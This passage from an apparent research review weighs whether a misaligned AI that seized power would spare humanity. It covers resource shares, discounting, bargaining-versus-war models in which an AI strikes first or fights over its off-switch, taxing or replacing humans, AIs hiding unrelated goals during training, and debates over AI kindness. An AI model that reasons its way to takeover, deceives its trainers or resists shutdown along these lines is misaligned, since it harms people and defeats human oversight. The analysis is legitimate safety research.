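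Someone who tithes gives a tenth of their income to a church, so they give more as they get richer, and they don't stop when a tenth becomes enough to buy a yacht. By contrast, someone who gives only when there is nothing they would rather buy may never give. Greenblatt predicts that an AI could care about people in the first way, so that it would still spend a billionth of its resources on them after learning that the universe was bigger than it had thought.

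As evidence, he says that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when leaving them alone meant giving up so little. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour humans, who would just happen to be using some of the matter when it took over. But people often care about more than that, and he thinks an AI might too.

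This seems right about people, but most people who refuse to kill for a galaxy do so because they think killing is wrong, however big the universe is. They aren't setting aside a share of their resources. An AI with a similar reluctance might spare people even if it had linear returns in everything else. The example therefore shows that a motive can outweigh even cosmic gains, but not how often an AI would have such a motive.

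Greenblatt defines a small motive as a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, so an AI with such a motive would give up that much by definition. This leaves open how likely an AI is to have one. Another commenter pointed out that slight concern is very valuable if sparing humans takes so few resources, but that this doesn't make it probable that an AI's concern works this way. The AI might instead decide how to use each block of resources separately, with humans always coming close but never ranking first. Or it might want to give small shares to so many things that it wouldn't have enough for them all. If it had a trillion minor causes and each deserved a billionth of its resources, they would need a thousand times everything it owned.

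One critic thought that setting aside shares made sense for humans and for minds that work like a parliament, with factions bargaining over what to do. A faction with very little influence could give up its say on everything else in return for the one thing it wanted, which would take few resources. But the critic thought this poorly described AIs that developers train by rewarding success. Another called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share the human tendency to ignore scale, and thought a general tendency of that kind would badly damage the AI's other abilities.

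That last claim seems too strong. An AI that couldn't tell one galaxy from a thousand would plan badly, but an AI could measure everything correctly and still have a few goals that don't grow with the size of the universe. Similarly, a person who gives away a tenth of their income still understands how much money they have. Greenblatt replied more cautiously that a superintelligence's preferences might not be fully linear, and might not concern only the final arrangement of matter, even if they were very inhuman in other ways. Neither side cited a study of how trained AIs make such choices.

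Ord's work sometimes supports Greenblatt's side, but it doesn't settle this dispute either. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) writes that humanity needn't rush into space, because what matters is the share of its potential that it loses each year. That makes sense when the gains from waiting, such as a safer launch, also grow with the amount at stake. Even to an agent with linear returns, a one-in-five-billion improvement in the chance of reaching 20 billion galaxies is worth about four galaxies. But the survival of the people now alive is a fixed benefit that doesn't grow with the number of galaxies within reach.

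Rival civilisations would make sparing people a larger sacrifice for an AI that set aside a share of its resources, and a smaller one for an AI with linear returns. If aliens confined the AI to a sphere with a radius of 100 million light years, it would have only about 4,000 galaxies at Ord's average density. A year's delay would then lose it a larger share of its galaxies than in an empty universe, but a smaller amount, little more than a ten-thousandth of a galaxy.

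### When a small motive isn't enough

Greenblatt himself lists cases in which an AI could care slightly about people, in his sense, and they would still die. In one, the AI is impatient enough that a month's delay now would lose it much more than one part in a million of everything it hoped for. The AI needn't be very impatient for this to hold. One that discounted the future by 1% a year would lose about one part in 1,200 by waiting a month, which is over fifty million times the share of galaxies it would lose through the same delay.

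A month's delay would lose the AI only a millionth of the future's value if it discounted the future by no more than about 0.0012% a year. At that rate, it would care half as much about something 58,000 years away as about the same thing today. For the loss to be only a billionth, the discount rate would have to be a thousand times lower. The claim that an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people therefore depends on it having almost no preference for getting things sooner.

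Greenblatt thinks impatience also has a benefit, because an impatient AI would have less reason to take over, especially if much of what it wanted would have lost its value by the time it won. It would also be more willing to accept a deal from humans. This helps if the AI wants everything within a week, but a takeover lasting a few years would still be well worth it to an AI that discounts by 1% a year. That AI would still be too impatient to accept a month's delay to spare humans if its motive for sparing them were very small.

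Preferences other than impatience could also make sparing humans a larger sacrifice for an AI. Christiano mentions an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant datacentre. Other planets would be no substitute for Earth, so the size of the universe would not help the people living on it. Greenblatt's estimate that an AI would lose almost nothing by giving up a star also assumes that the AI doesn't prefer nearby resources.

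A race between AIs would also raise the price, because rivals would keep expanding during the delay.

The last possibility is that the AI would be willing to use a few resources to spare humans but never gets round to it. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unconnected with their other activities, even when doing so would take few resources. Deciding what to do and finding someone to do it can take more effort than the task itself. Most people would give up a few cents to save a stranger's houseplant, but almost nobody goes looking for houseplants to save. An AI might similarly fail to spare humans by mistake, or because it has little capacity for pursuing small sources of value.

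Greenblatt considers it plausible but unlikely that an AI that wanted to spare humans would forget to do so, because an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better placed than a human organisation to deal with small matters. An AI planning factories across the whole planet would also find it hard to overlook eight billion people. Still, forgetting would do more harm here than with most minor wishes, which the AI could fulfil a thousand years later, because humans would die if it didn't build shelters for them before the oceans boiled.

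## The view that AIs would rather bargain than fight

Matthew Barnett, who works at Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, expects misaligned AIs to pursue their goals mostly through trade and compromise, even if they don't care about people. Fighting wastes resources and might end in defeat, so he thinks even a selfish agent usually does better making a deal. He puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5%, assuming that transformative AI arrives this century.

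Barnett made much of this case in April 2024, in comments on a post by Chris Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. The post shared a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, partly because power is useful for many different goals. Barnett replied that this argument proves too much, since many powerful groups have different goals from their neighbours and don't try to conquer them. Many sets of people together control over 99% of the world's wealth and could seize the rest if they united. They don't, largely because they aren't coordinated, and AIs might not be coordinated either.

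Barnett added that economists often model people, firms and countries as if they didn't care about one another, and that these models rarely predict war as the norm. When he asks people whether genetically engineered humans would try to disempower ordinary ones, most predict that the two groups would trade instead, even if the engineered humans became much smarter. They usually attribute this to shared values, whereas he attributes it to the losses that war brings.

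Dung answered that a single human who cared nothing for others, acted in a coordinated way and had enough power would plausibly try to take control of humanity. This is a good reply if one AI gains a decisive advantage. But Barnett imagines a world full of very capable AIs, where being clever doesn't give any of them much power over the rest, just as owning a gun doesn't make someone powerful if everyone else has one.

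### Deals and takeovers

Barnett complained that "disempowerment" covers both a future in which humans earn less than 1% of the world's income but live well and one in which AIs keep them poor and oppressed. He considers the first acceptable and more or less the default. Since power gained through honest deals isn't a takeover in Greenblatt's sense, Barnett's argument is mainly a reason to think a takeover is less likely, and it bears less on whether people would survive one.

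A preference for bargaining could raise the share of takeovers that kill everyone. Suppose that 40 out of 100 possible futures contain a takeover, and that everyone dies in 20 of those. Now suppose that the AIs would bargain instead in 20 of the 40, mostly the milder cases, and that everyone would have died in only five of these. Extinction now happens in 15 futures rather than 20, but the 20 remaining takeovers kill everyone 75% of the time rather than 50%.

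Bargaining could still affect who survives a takeover. An AI might promise to spare people in return for their surrender and then keep its word, or it might find after winning that people are worth more to it alive.

### Why rational parties fight

Barnett bases his argument on a standard theory of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational states fight, given that fighting destroys things they could have shared. In his example, two people can divide $100 in any way they agree on, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

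The same reasoning works when one side is much stronger. Let p be an AI's chance of winning a war against humanity, and let a and b be what the war would cost the AI and the humans, as fractions of everything at stake. If neither side minds risk, both prefer a deal to war whenever

p − a < the AI's share < p + b

Since war always involves some loss, there is always a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Barnett is right that this doesn't depend on the two sides having similar values or power. But the terms get worse for humans as the AI gets stronger. The most humans can get is (1 − p) + a, where 1 − p is their chance of winning and a is the AI's loss from fighting, as a share of the stake. If the odds are even and the AI would lose 20% of the stake by fighting, humans can get up to 70%. If the AI is 99% sure to win and would lose only 1%, they can get at most 2%.

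Two per cent of Earth wouldn't keep everyone alive, since housing eight billion people at Bangladesh's density would take about 4% of the land, and farming now uses about a third. But if the AI wants the reachable universe, a month's delay to shelter everyone would forfeit only about one part in 66 billion of it. An AI with even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a war should therefore prefer to promise people shelter, if that would persuade them not to fight.

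Before a takeover, there is almost certainly some bargain that would leave everyone alive and that the AI would prefer to war. But once the AI has won, it no longer risks losing, so it has no selfish reason to keep its promise.

Fearon explains war by the obstacles that stop rational parties from finding such bargains or sticking to them. One obstacle is private information. If both people in his example are certain they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 gives both that much. They can't just tell each other what they know, because each gains by exaggerating their chances, and someone who explains how they would win may give the other a chance to prevent it.

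In the comments on Leong's post, the cryptographer Wei Dai suggested that an AI might put its chance of victory at 99% while humans put their own at 50%. These estimates add up to 149%, so no deal would satisfy both unless the costs of war came to at least 49% of the stake. Barnett agreed that human irrationality could plausibly start a war, but didn't think this was the default. He argued that most people aren't in a war zone at any given time even though humans are already irrational, and he saw no reason why making one side more rational should make war more likely. Dai replied that people have a long record of human wars to judge their chances from, but no record of wars with AIs.

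The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, agrees with Dai that misjudgement is a serious danger. He says in the forum post *Will AI and humanity go to war* that an exchange between Barnett and Dai partly inspired the paper. Goldstein argues that there is a significant chance of war between humans and AIs of roughly human power. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's score on a test into its chance of winning a conflict. Humans might also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so never think of bargaining with them. An AI could correct such misjudgements by demonstrating what it can do, but that might persuade people to shut it down while they still could.

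Fearon's next obstacle is that the parties may be unable to trust each other. He compares them to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. Repeated dealings don't help either, because a gunslinger who trusts the wrong person gets killed.

In Fearon's model, no peace is stable if striking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than the combined losses from war, measured as a share of what the sides are fighting over. Suppose an AI would win 90% of the time if it struck first, but only 10% if humans struck first by shutting down its datacentres. The difference is 80 percentage points, so peace would be stable only if their combined losses were at least 80% of what was at stake. Fearon doubts that states have faced such an extreme case, even in July 1914,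 and thinks first-strike advantages usually just make it harder to agree. An AI that people could switch off within minutes seems much closer to the extreme case than any of those states.

The remaining obstacle is that some stakes, such as the throne of Spain, are hard to divide. Fearon finds this less convincing, because one side can usually compensate the other, or they can draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done for construction contracts. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even when a prize can't be divided, there are agreements that both sides prefer to war, and that the real problem is getting them to keep those agreements. Humans and AIs could divide land and energy fairly easily. An off-switch would be harder to divide, and Goldstein points out that any compromise over it would change who had power over whom.

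These obstacles don't make war inevitable. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. It compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads. Goldstein gives good reasons to think that a war between humans and AIs is possible, but Fearon's theory doesn't supply a probability.

### Whether a bargain would last

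A deal might suit both sides today but no longer hold once AIs become more powerful. Fearon uses the same problem to explain preventive war, in which a declining power attacks a rival before the rival grows too strong.

Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning a war this year, but would have a 90% chance in any later year. Each side values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, so permanent control of everything is worth ten times as much as control for this year alone. If control for this year is worth 1, humans who fight now have a 70% chance of winning 10. If they lose 0.5 from the war whether or not they win, fighting is worth 6.5 to them.

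The AI can offer the humans at most everything this year in return for peace, and that is worth 1. From next year on, it could demand 95%, because the humans would then accept the remaining 5% rather than fight with a 10% chance of winning. That 5% adds only 0.45 to the value of peace, for a total of 1.45. The humans therefore attack, even though neither side has bluffed or misjudged anything. The AI would promise them more, but they know it would have no reason to keep the promise.

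The model assumes that humans are indifferent to risk. People who mainly want to stay alive might take a secure 5% over a war they had a 30% chance of losing. They would be less likely to start a war, but if the AI kept getting stronger, they might keep conceding until they had nothing left.

Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of war. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon which suggests that rational parties may still be able to bargain if power shifts gradually. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow quickly, perhaps in sudden jumps, so he recommends limiting their growth. Powell also notes that a state may fight because deterring an enemy forever would take more resources than trying to eliminate it. This might tempt a weak AI, but a powerful one would gain almost nothing from fighting if Christiano and Shulman are right that it could police humanity with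 few resources.

Goldstein also suggests giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, an idea that he and the legal scholar Peter Salib discuss in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). These rights would make trade easier, so both sides would have more to lose from war. Fearon's model helps explain why this might work. An AI gets nothing from peace if it is someone's property, owns nothing and can expect its owner to delete it. If it had a 10% chance of winning a war, and would suffer losses worth 5% of the stake whether it won or lost, it would gain 5% of the stake on average by fighting. Peace would be better for it if the law reliably let it keep 6%.

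Legal rights would therefore be most useful while AIs were still weak enough to need human courts. But AIs that could own property might also become rich and powerful, which is the sort of shift in power that makes bargains fail. Once AIs could take whatever they wanted, the courts could no longer make them keep the bargain.

Others who share Barnett's optimism reply that AIs would still want the rule of law, because each would want protection from the others. In their analogy, if a society confiscated the wealth of everyone over 80, younger people would worry that they might be next. AIs might also expect newer models to make them obsolete, and would then have a reason to protect those who can no longer compete.

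Dai was doubtful. He expected humans to consume much more than they produced, and pointed out that societies have often killed or dispossessed such classes, for example landlords after communist takeovers. AIs could take humans' property and still keep strict laws among themselves, as long as none of them thought it might be treated the same way next. They would more plausibly protect everyone if they differed so much in power that many of them feared ending up in the humans' position.

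### Trading, taxing and stealing

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) makes an argument for human survival that doesn't require the AI to keep any promise. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, so the AI must decide whether to buy it or steal it.

In the simplest version of his model, humans can still punish the AI. The AI would most like to steal unpunished, but it would rather trade than be punished. It therefore trades if humans would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it. If they would lose more, the AI knows they won't punish it, so it steals.

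Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish. If there are rival AIs, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so the local AI may take only part of their zinc to avoid driving them away. If there are no rivals and people can't leave, the AI may still tax them rather than take everything, because people who lose everything will produce less afterwards.

Let S be what the AI gets in the first year by taking everything, s what it can take in each later year from a population that now produces less, and T what it can collect in tax every year. Let δ be the value it places on next year's gains as a fraction of this year's. The AI taxes people if

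T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The AI then taxes people if δ is at least 60/90, or two thirds. With a δ of 0.9, it expects 400 from taxing and 190 from stealing. With a δ of 0.5, it expects 80 from taxing and 110 from stealing, so it takes everything at once.

Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient, since it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan. In his view, the worst outcome would happen only if humans had no way to punish the AI and no rival to flee to, and the AI was too impatient to wait for future output.

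The version in which the AI has no rivals is the most relevant to surviving a takeover. The AI has all the power and doesn't pay for anything, but people stay alive because it profits from their work. Thompson accepts that the AI could enslave them, but argues that it would still provide food and healthcare if this made them more productive.

In his last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. Humans respond by producing only enough zinc for themselves unless the AI pays in advance. If buying zinc is worth 20 to the AI and leaving people alone is worth 15, it pays as long as it values zinc delivered later at 75% or more of zinc delivered now.

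This result depends on a change in the AI's payoffs. In the taxation version, the AI gains more by stealing from the poorer population than by trading with it. In the last version, the AI gains less by stealing from people who produce only for themselves than by trading with them or even leaving them alone. Thompson justifies this by saying that the AI could use the effort better elsewhere. If stealing from them were still worth more than trading, the AI would take what little they had.

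### What people could still sell

Thompson's AI spares people because it wants what they produce. In a footnote he defends this with the law of comparative advantage: even if the AI could make zinc better than people can, it might prefer to use its computing power for interstellar engineering and leave zinc to them. Yudkowsky objects to such arguments on the grounds that the AI might want the land more than the labour. His objection applies here too, because Thompson doesn't give the AI the option of clearing people off the land and using it for its own machines.

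Adding that option to the example can reverse the result. Suppose it costs the AI 100 at the start to replace people with machines, which then produce 60 every year. With a δ of 0.9, replacing people is worth 500, compared with 400 from taxing them. The AI now steals everything if δ is below two thirds, taxes people if δ is between two thirds and four fifths, and replaces them if δ is higher. Patience protects people in Thompson's model because he assumes they remain the best source of zinc. If machines could make more from the same land, a patient AI would have more reason to invest in getting rid of people.

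Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them, and that if its pollution harmed them, they might be able to pay it to stop. But if humans had nothing the AI wanted, it is hard to see what they could pay with.

People often argue that superintelligences wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. The AI researcher Katja Grace questions this comparison in her 2023 essay *We don't trade with ants*. She argues that ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning or repairing places people can't reach, in return for a little food. The main obstacle is that people can't communicate with ants. AIs can already talk to people, so the comparison may be a poor guide to how they would treat us.

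Grace is right that a large difference in power doesn't by itself rule out trade. But a homeowner who could talk to ants would have no reason to hire them if tiny robots did the same work for less than the cost of the ants' food. People don't have such robots yet, which is partly why an ant's work would be valuable. An AI that could run the world without people could probably build replacements for them. Trade would protect people for longer if AIs became very intelligent well before robots could do most physical work.

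Goldstein limits his own analysis for a similar reason. He says that models of strategic conflict have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because the cost of fighting shrinks as the difference in power grows. Barnett considers the models robust to differences in power. Fearon's model partly supports both views. The AI still prefers some bargain to war, but the share that humans can demand approaches zero as p approaches 1 and a approaches zero.

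### Coexistence between unequal groups

The historical record is hard to interpret because nobody is sure why the strong so often leave the weak alone. Dai thought there would be more wars without empathy. Barnett answered that people presumably had empathy in 1500 too, when war was more common. He suggested that greater wealth, trade, older populations and women's votes might explain this century's relative peace, but said he had little confidence in any of these explanations. Only trade might carry over directly to AIs, and only while they could gain from trading with humans.

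The historical record shows that conquest needn't lead to extermination. Feudal lords took much of what their serfs produced but still needed them to farm the land, which fits Thompson's model quite well. The record is less reassuring when the stronger side wants the land and can do without the people on it, as was often true of European settlers in the Americas.

Biology provides more hopeful examples. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away. The monkeys' presence also helps the wolves catch rodents. Humans swim away from jellyfish, mostly ignore plankton, and protect bees because they pollinate crops. Some optimists argue that such arrangements are far more common than extermination, and that greater intelligence wouldn't change this because it makes it easier to avoid another species as well as to kill it.

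These optimists also acknowledge that people have destroyed many rainforest species without meaning them any harm. Plankton aren't a better comparison just because they may be more numerous. People mostly leave plankton alone because people have little other use for the water, but clear rainforests because they want the land. If the AI built its first factories on Earth, humans would be in much the same position as the rainforest animals.

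## Whether an AI would care about the people already alive

An AI could value humans and still kill everyone on Earth. It might want a planet full of people but decide that it could make better ones, happier or more grateful, from the same material. An AI's own values would save people only if it cared at least slightly about humans, or about some wider class of creatures that includes them, and also cared about the particular humans already alive.

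Christiano and Soares argued over both points in a long exchange of comments. Christiano used "kindness" narrowly to mean respect for the preferences of weak agents that already exist, and measured it by the share of resources an agent would devote to it. He thought humanity would devote far more than a millionth, and he understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. He found it striking that they were so sure an AI would be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

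### A trace of kindness

Christiano's case rests on how messy preferences are. People want a great many loosely related things, and an AI with similarly untidy preferences would have many chances to end up with one that favoured weak agents. Suppose its preferences come in n independent parts, each with a small chance q of being kind. The chance that at least one part is kind is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in a thousand, ten parts give a 1% chance and a thousand parts give 63%. This assumes the parts are fairly independent, as Christiano recognises. If a single training process pushes all thousand in the same direction, the chance may be hardly higher than with one part.

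Christiano also sees little that would remove slight kindness once it had appeared. A preference that uses a trillionth of an AI's resources barely affects how well the AI does anything else, so training would hardly select against it. Whether an AI is slightly kind would then depend on accidents of how its mind formed. He doesn't see why those accidents should favour kindness less in machine learning than in evolution, which wasn't aimed at kindness. AIs learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and developers reward them for treating people well.

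Yudkowsky answers, in Christiano's summary, that human kindness has many contingent causes. Our ancestors had to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship. They mostly lived among allies, and they used empathy to predict what others would do. On this view, evolved aliens might have a 5% chance of becoming kind in a similar way, and AIs almost none. Christiano thinks the list supports the opposite conclusion. If ten things each made humans a little kinder, another species that lacked some of them would probably have others. The list would make kindness improbable only if kindness required all ten, and nobody has shown that it does.

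He did find one argument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were still not very intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, so training has more opportunity to remove kindness. But it would do so only if kindness lowered the AI's scores. One reader whom Christiano persuaded about aliens remained pessimistic about AIs, because the reader expected an AI to become powerful enough to take over before it valued kindness at all, even if it behaved kindly and had an accurate concept of kindness.

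Competition after training might also affect whether AIs care about humans. A commenter in a later discussion imagined AIs building successors over many generations, with those best at seizing resources multiplying fastest. The commenter thought slight concern for humans would be among the first traits to disappear. Greenblatt replied that an AI could care about both humans and its own long-run power, and do whatever kept it competitive. But the AI would have to spare people while it was still competing.

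In the comments on his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated a roughly 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to be willing to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. On Ord's figures, that share would cover a delay of six or seven months. Greenblatt said this estimate and a related one were perhaps a bit less optimistic than his view when he wrote the notes.

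### Caring in the right way

Soares claims that getting an AI to care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it reflects and grows more capable, is almost as hard as full alignment. His reason is that most of the difficulty lies in getting the AI to care about the right thing, which even slight care requires.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives examples. An AI that had absorbed every human value except the love of novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever. An AI that wanted free people to get what they want, and spent a billionth of the universe on it, might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might count nearly all animals equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Or it might put digitised people in a simulation and leave them alone, and the first to master the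 controls would rule the rest until the stars died out. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these examples to show how many different outcomes the idea allows, not to predict what would happen.

Christiano thought this misdescribed how caring works, because when people try to help some creatures and the creatures hate it, they usually try something else. An AI would only have to notice that humans don't want to die, not work out what they would want after ideal reflection. Soares replied that he was less worried about help people openly disliked than about a series of changes that people accepted one by one but that ended somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

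Christiano has the stronger argument on survival. Few human wishes are simpler or more widely shared than the wish not to be killed, and an AI that took account of human preferences in almost any form would encounter it. Soares's argument works better against the hope of a good life under the AI. He partly accepted this, writing that the exchange was moving him towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep existing people and warp them rather than kill them. He thought the argument plausibly supported at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of this, but hadn't reached a final view.

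Whether a misaligned AI would care about people depends largely on how it became misaligned. If its goals are a distorted version of what its developers intended, they could well still include some concern for people. If it acquired an unrelated goal and behaved well in training only to hide it, there is no particular reason to expect such concern. Several commenters thought the two camps really disagreed about how misalignment would arise, and that their argument about kindness mostly followed from that.

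One critic of Greenblatt's optimism objected that if AIs really do tend to respect the wishes of existing agents, alignment should be fairly easy, because developers would just have to amplify that tendency. But developers can't easily amplify a motive if they can't see it or measure its strength. The motive could also be common enough to save lives but far too weak and unreliable to justify trusting AIs with control of the world.

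### Kindness that stops at the in-group

Another commenter argues that the human example is less reassuring than Christiano suggests. Gandhi and Hitler each had millions of ordinary followers, whose kindness to a given group depended on whether they counted its members as their own. People can show outsiders no kindness at all, so "a sliver of kindness from humans" could mean almost anything. An AI that learned from people to look after its own kind might conclude that its own kind was AIs.

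The same commenter asked how many of your children would have to face starvation before you would kill a dog for meat. An AI that could turn any matter into descendants it loved might think it always faces that choice. Someone else argued that farm animals would be better off if humans ignored them, because although people may spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal welfare, they spend far more on meat, cheese and eggs.

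Christiano already accepts that people kill cows to get something they want, and claims only that they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. The comparison with farming would matter more for an AI that wanted something from human bodies than for one that would only finish its factories a month sooner by killing people. The point about in-groups is harder to answer, because a single AI might turn out like one of the many people who have no concern for outsiders.

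### Existing people and possible people

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought it more likely than not that, after enough reflection, he would not favor beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over others who could have lived instead. If a well-meaning human could reach that view, a well-meaning AI could too.

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the happiness of a new person can make up for the loss of an existing one. On the total view, which Derek Parfit examined at length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the better outcome is the one with more total wellbeing, whoever has it. Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody, and that nobody is worse off for never having existed. Jan Narveson gave the idea its best-known form in 1973, when he favoured making people happy but was neutral about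 making happy people. Another approach considers what existing agents want instead of adding up wellbeing. On this approach, a person's wish to go on living is a reason not to kill them, however happy their replacement would be.

Suppose eight billion people each have 40 units of wellbeing ahead of them. An AI could leave them alone. It could kill them painlessly and create ten billion new people with 60 units each. Or it could alter their brains without asking, so that each of them had 60 units instead.

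| View | Leave people alone | Replace everyone | Alter everyone without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 320 billion | 600 billion | 480 billion |
| Person-affecting | 320 billion | 0 | 480 billion, if they are still the same people |
| Respect for wishes | allowed | wrong, except for those who agree | wrong, except for those who agree |

On the total view, the AI should replace everyone. On a person-affecting view it should not, because the new people's 600 billion units give no reason to create them, but the alteration may well be acceptable. Only respect for people's wishes rules out both replacing everyone and altering them. If 80 million people volunteered for replacement, the AI could replace them but would have to leave the other 7.92 billion as they were.

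Sparing humanity would delay an AI that held the total view, even if it made its happy new people elsewhere. A month's delay would put at least 15 billion stars out of reach. If each of those stars could support just ten people with 60 units apiece, the AI would lose nine trillion units by waiting, to save 320 billion. It would be one of the AIs with linear returns discussed above, producing happy people.

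Both traditional views have awkward consequences. The total view would also favour replacing the eight billion with a trillion people who have half a unit each, since that makes 500 billion units in total. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. Person-affecting views have problems when a choice changes who will be born. If a government exhausts its country's resources, people two centuries later will be poorer. But the policy will also have changed who met and had children, so those people would never have lived without it. On a strict person-affecting view, the policy has harmed none of them. Parfit thought this showed that something was missing from such views, and an AI that began with one might abandon it for the same reason.

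Habryka's own worry went beyond impartiality. He suspected that "agent", "preference" and "existing" are confused ideas that a far more intelligent mind would discard. Modern people have stopped thinking in terms of sky gods, and don't feel that they betrayed them by no longer making sacrifices. An AI might similarly stop thinking in terms of what humans want.

Greenblatt found it implausible that most people, on reflection, would want to kill others who wished to live. He could imagine giving up his own existence for a better use of the resources, but only because he would agree to it. Someone else pointed out that an AI with some kindness would have a say in its own development, and wouldn't put itself through reflection that it expected to end in something horrifying. This is a fair answer if the AI can foresee where the reflection leads, but Habryka's comparison with the gods concerns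 changes that people don't see coming and don't regret afterwards.

### Being nicer than a paperclip maximiser

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the same problem in an essay on being "nicer than Clippy". Clippy is a nickname for an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. He observes that a powerful enough utilitarian agent would kill everyone too, because human bodies produce pleasure inefficiently and their atoms could be rearranged to produce more. An agent is therefore not safe to live near just because it prefers pleasure to paperclips.

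Carlsmith identifies niceness as what is missing, using a conversation between Yudkowsky and the podcaster Lex Fridman. Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer belonging to very slow aliens who practised something like factory farming. Yudkowsky presumed, and Fridman eventually agreed, that Fridman wouldn't simply slaughter the aliens on his way out. Carlsmith takes this niceness to involve giving other people's preferences, and those of the aliens, some weight in themselves, so the aliens' wish not to die counts against killing them. He doesn't think an agent should serve everyone's preferences equally, because it would then have to serve sadists and paperclip maximisers, and decide what to do about people who don't exist yet.

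Much of this niceness means respecting boundaries. Carlsmith imagines a sect of law-abiding, otherwise ordinary people who spend their money on paperclips and stack them in their gardens. A utilitarian might regret the waste, but a liberal would leave them alone, and Carlsmith thinks a powerful agent should also leave alone beings whose values differ from its own. Respect for boundaries, like a refusal to kill someone to gain a galaxy, doesn't depend on how much there is to gain.

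Carlsmith doesn't predict that AIs will have such an ethic, or claim that many kinds of agent would converge on it. He also admits that it has many hard cases, such as when something becomes someone's property and whether wild animals have rights to their territory. An AI would face a similar question about sunlight. If it decided that nobody owns the Sun, it could take the sunlight and leave everyone to freeze, even while carefully avoiding touching anyone.

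### Facsimiles and weak aliens

When Christiano pressed him in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares said he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he didn't think this would save anyone. He expected the AI to build an optimised facsimile, and he counts that outcome as the AI killing us. He compared this to how humans might preserve nature. People with the power to do so might end the suffering of wild animals and change the rest to their taste, and the result would no longer be the environment they had set out to save.

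A commenter in the later discussion gave more familiar examples. Someone who loves their country's culture might, if they could rewrite every detail, change it so much that others who love it would be appalled. People love dogs but have made them more obedient and better looking. The commenter saw friendship as one exception, since most people wouldn't take their friends apart and put them back together more attractively. But a long cultural history has shaped human friendship, and the commenter expected an AI to care about humans the way people care about animals or cultures.

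Another commenter replied that a nice person isn't trying to be as nice as possible. The worry about facsimiles assumes that the AI searches for whatever best satisfies its idea of a human, which will probably produce something strange, but a motive to treat existing people decently doesn't require such a search. Vladimir Nesov, another participant, suggested that the simplest form of this kindness would be strict non-intervention, in which the AI sets aside some resources for people and otherwise leaves them alone.

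Christiano tested these ideas by imagining the roles reversed, with humans about to meet a weaker species. The species is very alien, but it can talk and knows roughly what it wants. The humans would gain nothing by killing its members. One of the aliens hopes the humans will let its species carry on with a trillionth of the universe. Another is sure the humans will have strong opinions about alien society and will make changes as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the first alien has the better argument, because people who try to respect others' preferences usually have some regard for autonomy.

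Soares doubted that people would leave young aliens alone to mature, and thought they would want to teach the aliens the meaning of friendship. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that shared more of what he valued. Somebody then asked why people who feared making a mess of alien lives wouldn't stay away.

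A commenter on Greenblatt's notes proposed a harder case, in which the planet's conscious creatures firmly believe that the best possible future is to build a superintelligence and let it turn them all into paperclips, including their children. They would object strongly to any attempt to stop them. The commenter predicted that many humans would demand intervention by force. That seems right, and those humans would be acting out of concern for the children. An AI that cared about people might similarly find something in human society that it couldn't bear to leave alone, perhaps factory farming. But it could end factory farming without killing anyone, just as the humans in the example would be trying to save lives.

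Together, these cases make interference look much more likely than extermination. Whether people would count as surviving it depends on how far it goes. By Greenblatt's definition, an AI that rewrote people into its ideal of humanity would have killed them, even if their bodies stayed alive.

### What current models choose

Researchers have begun to measure what language models prefer. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they would rather have, and fitted a scale of utilities to the answers. They used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome varies a little from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ. The chance of choosing x over y is then

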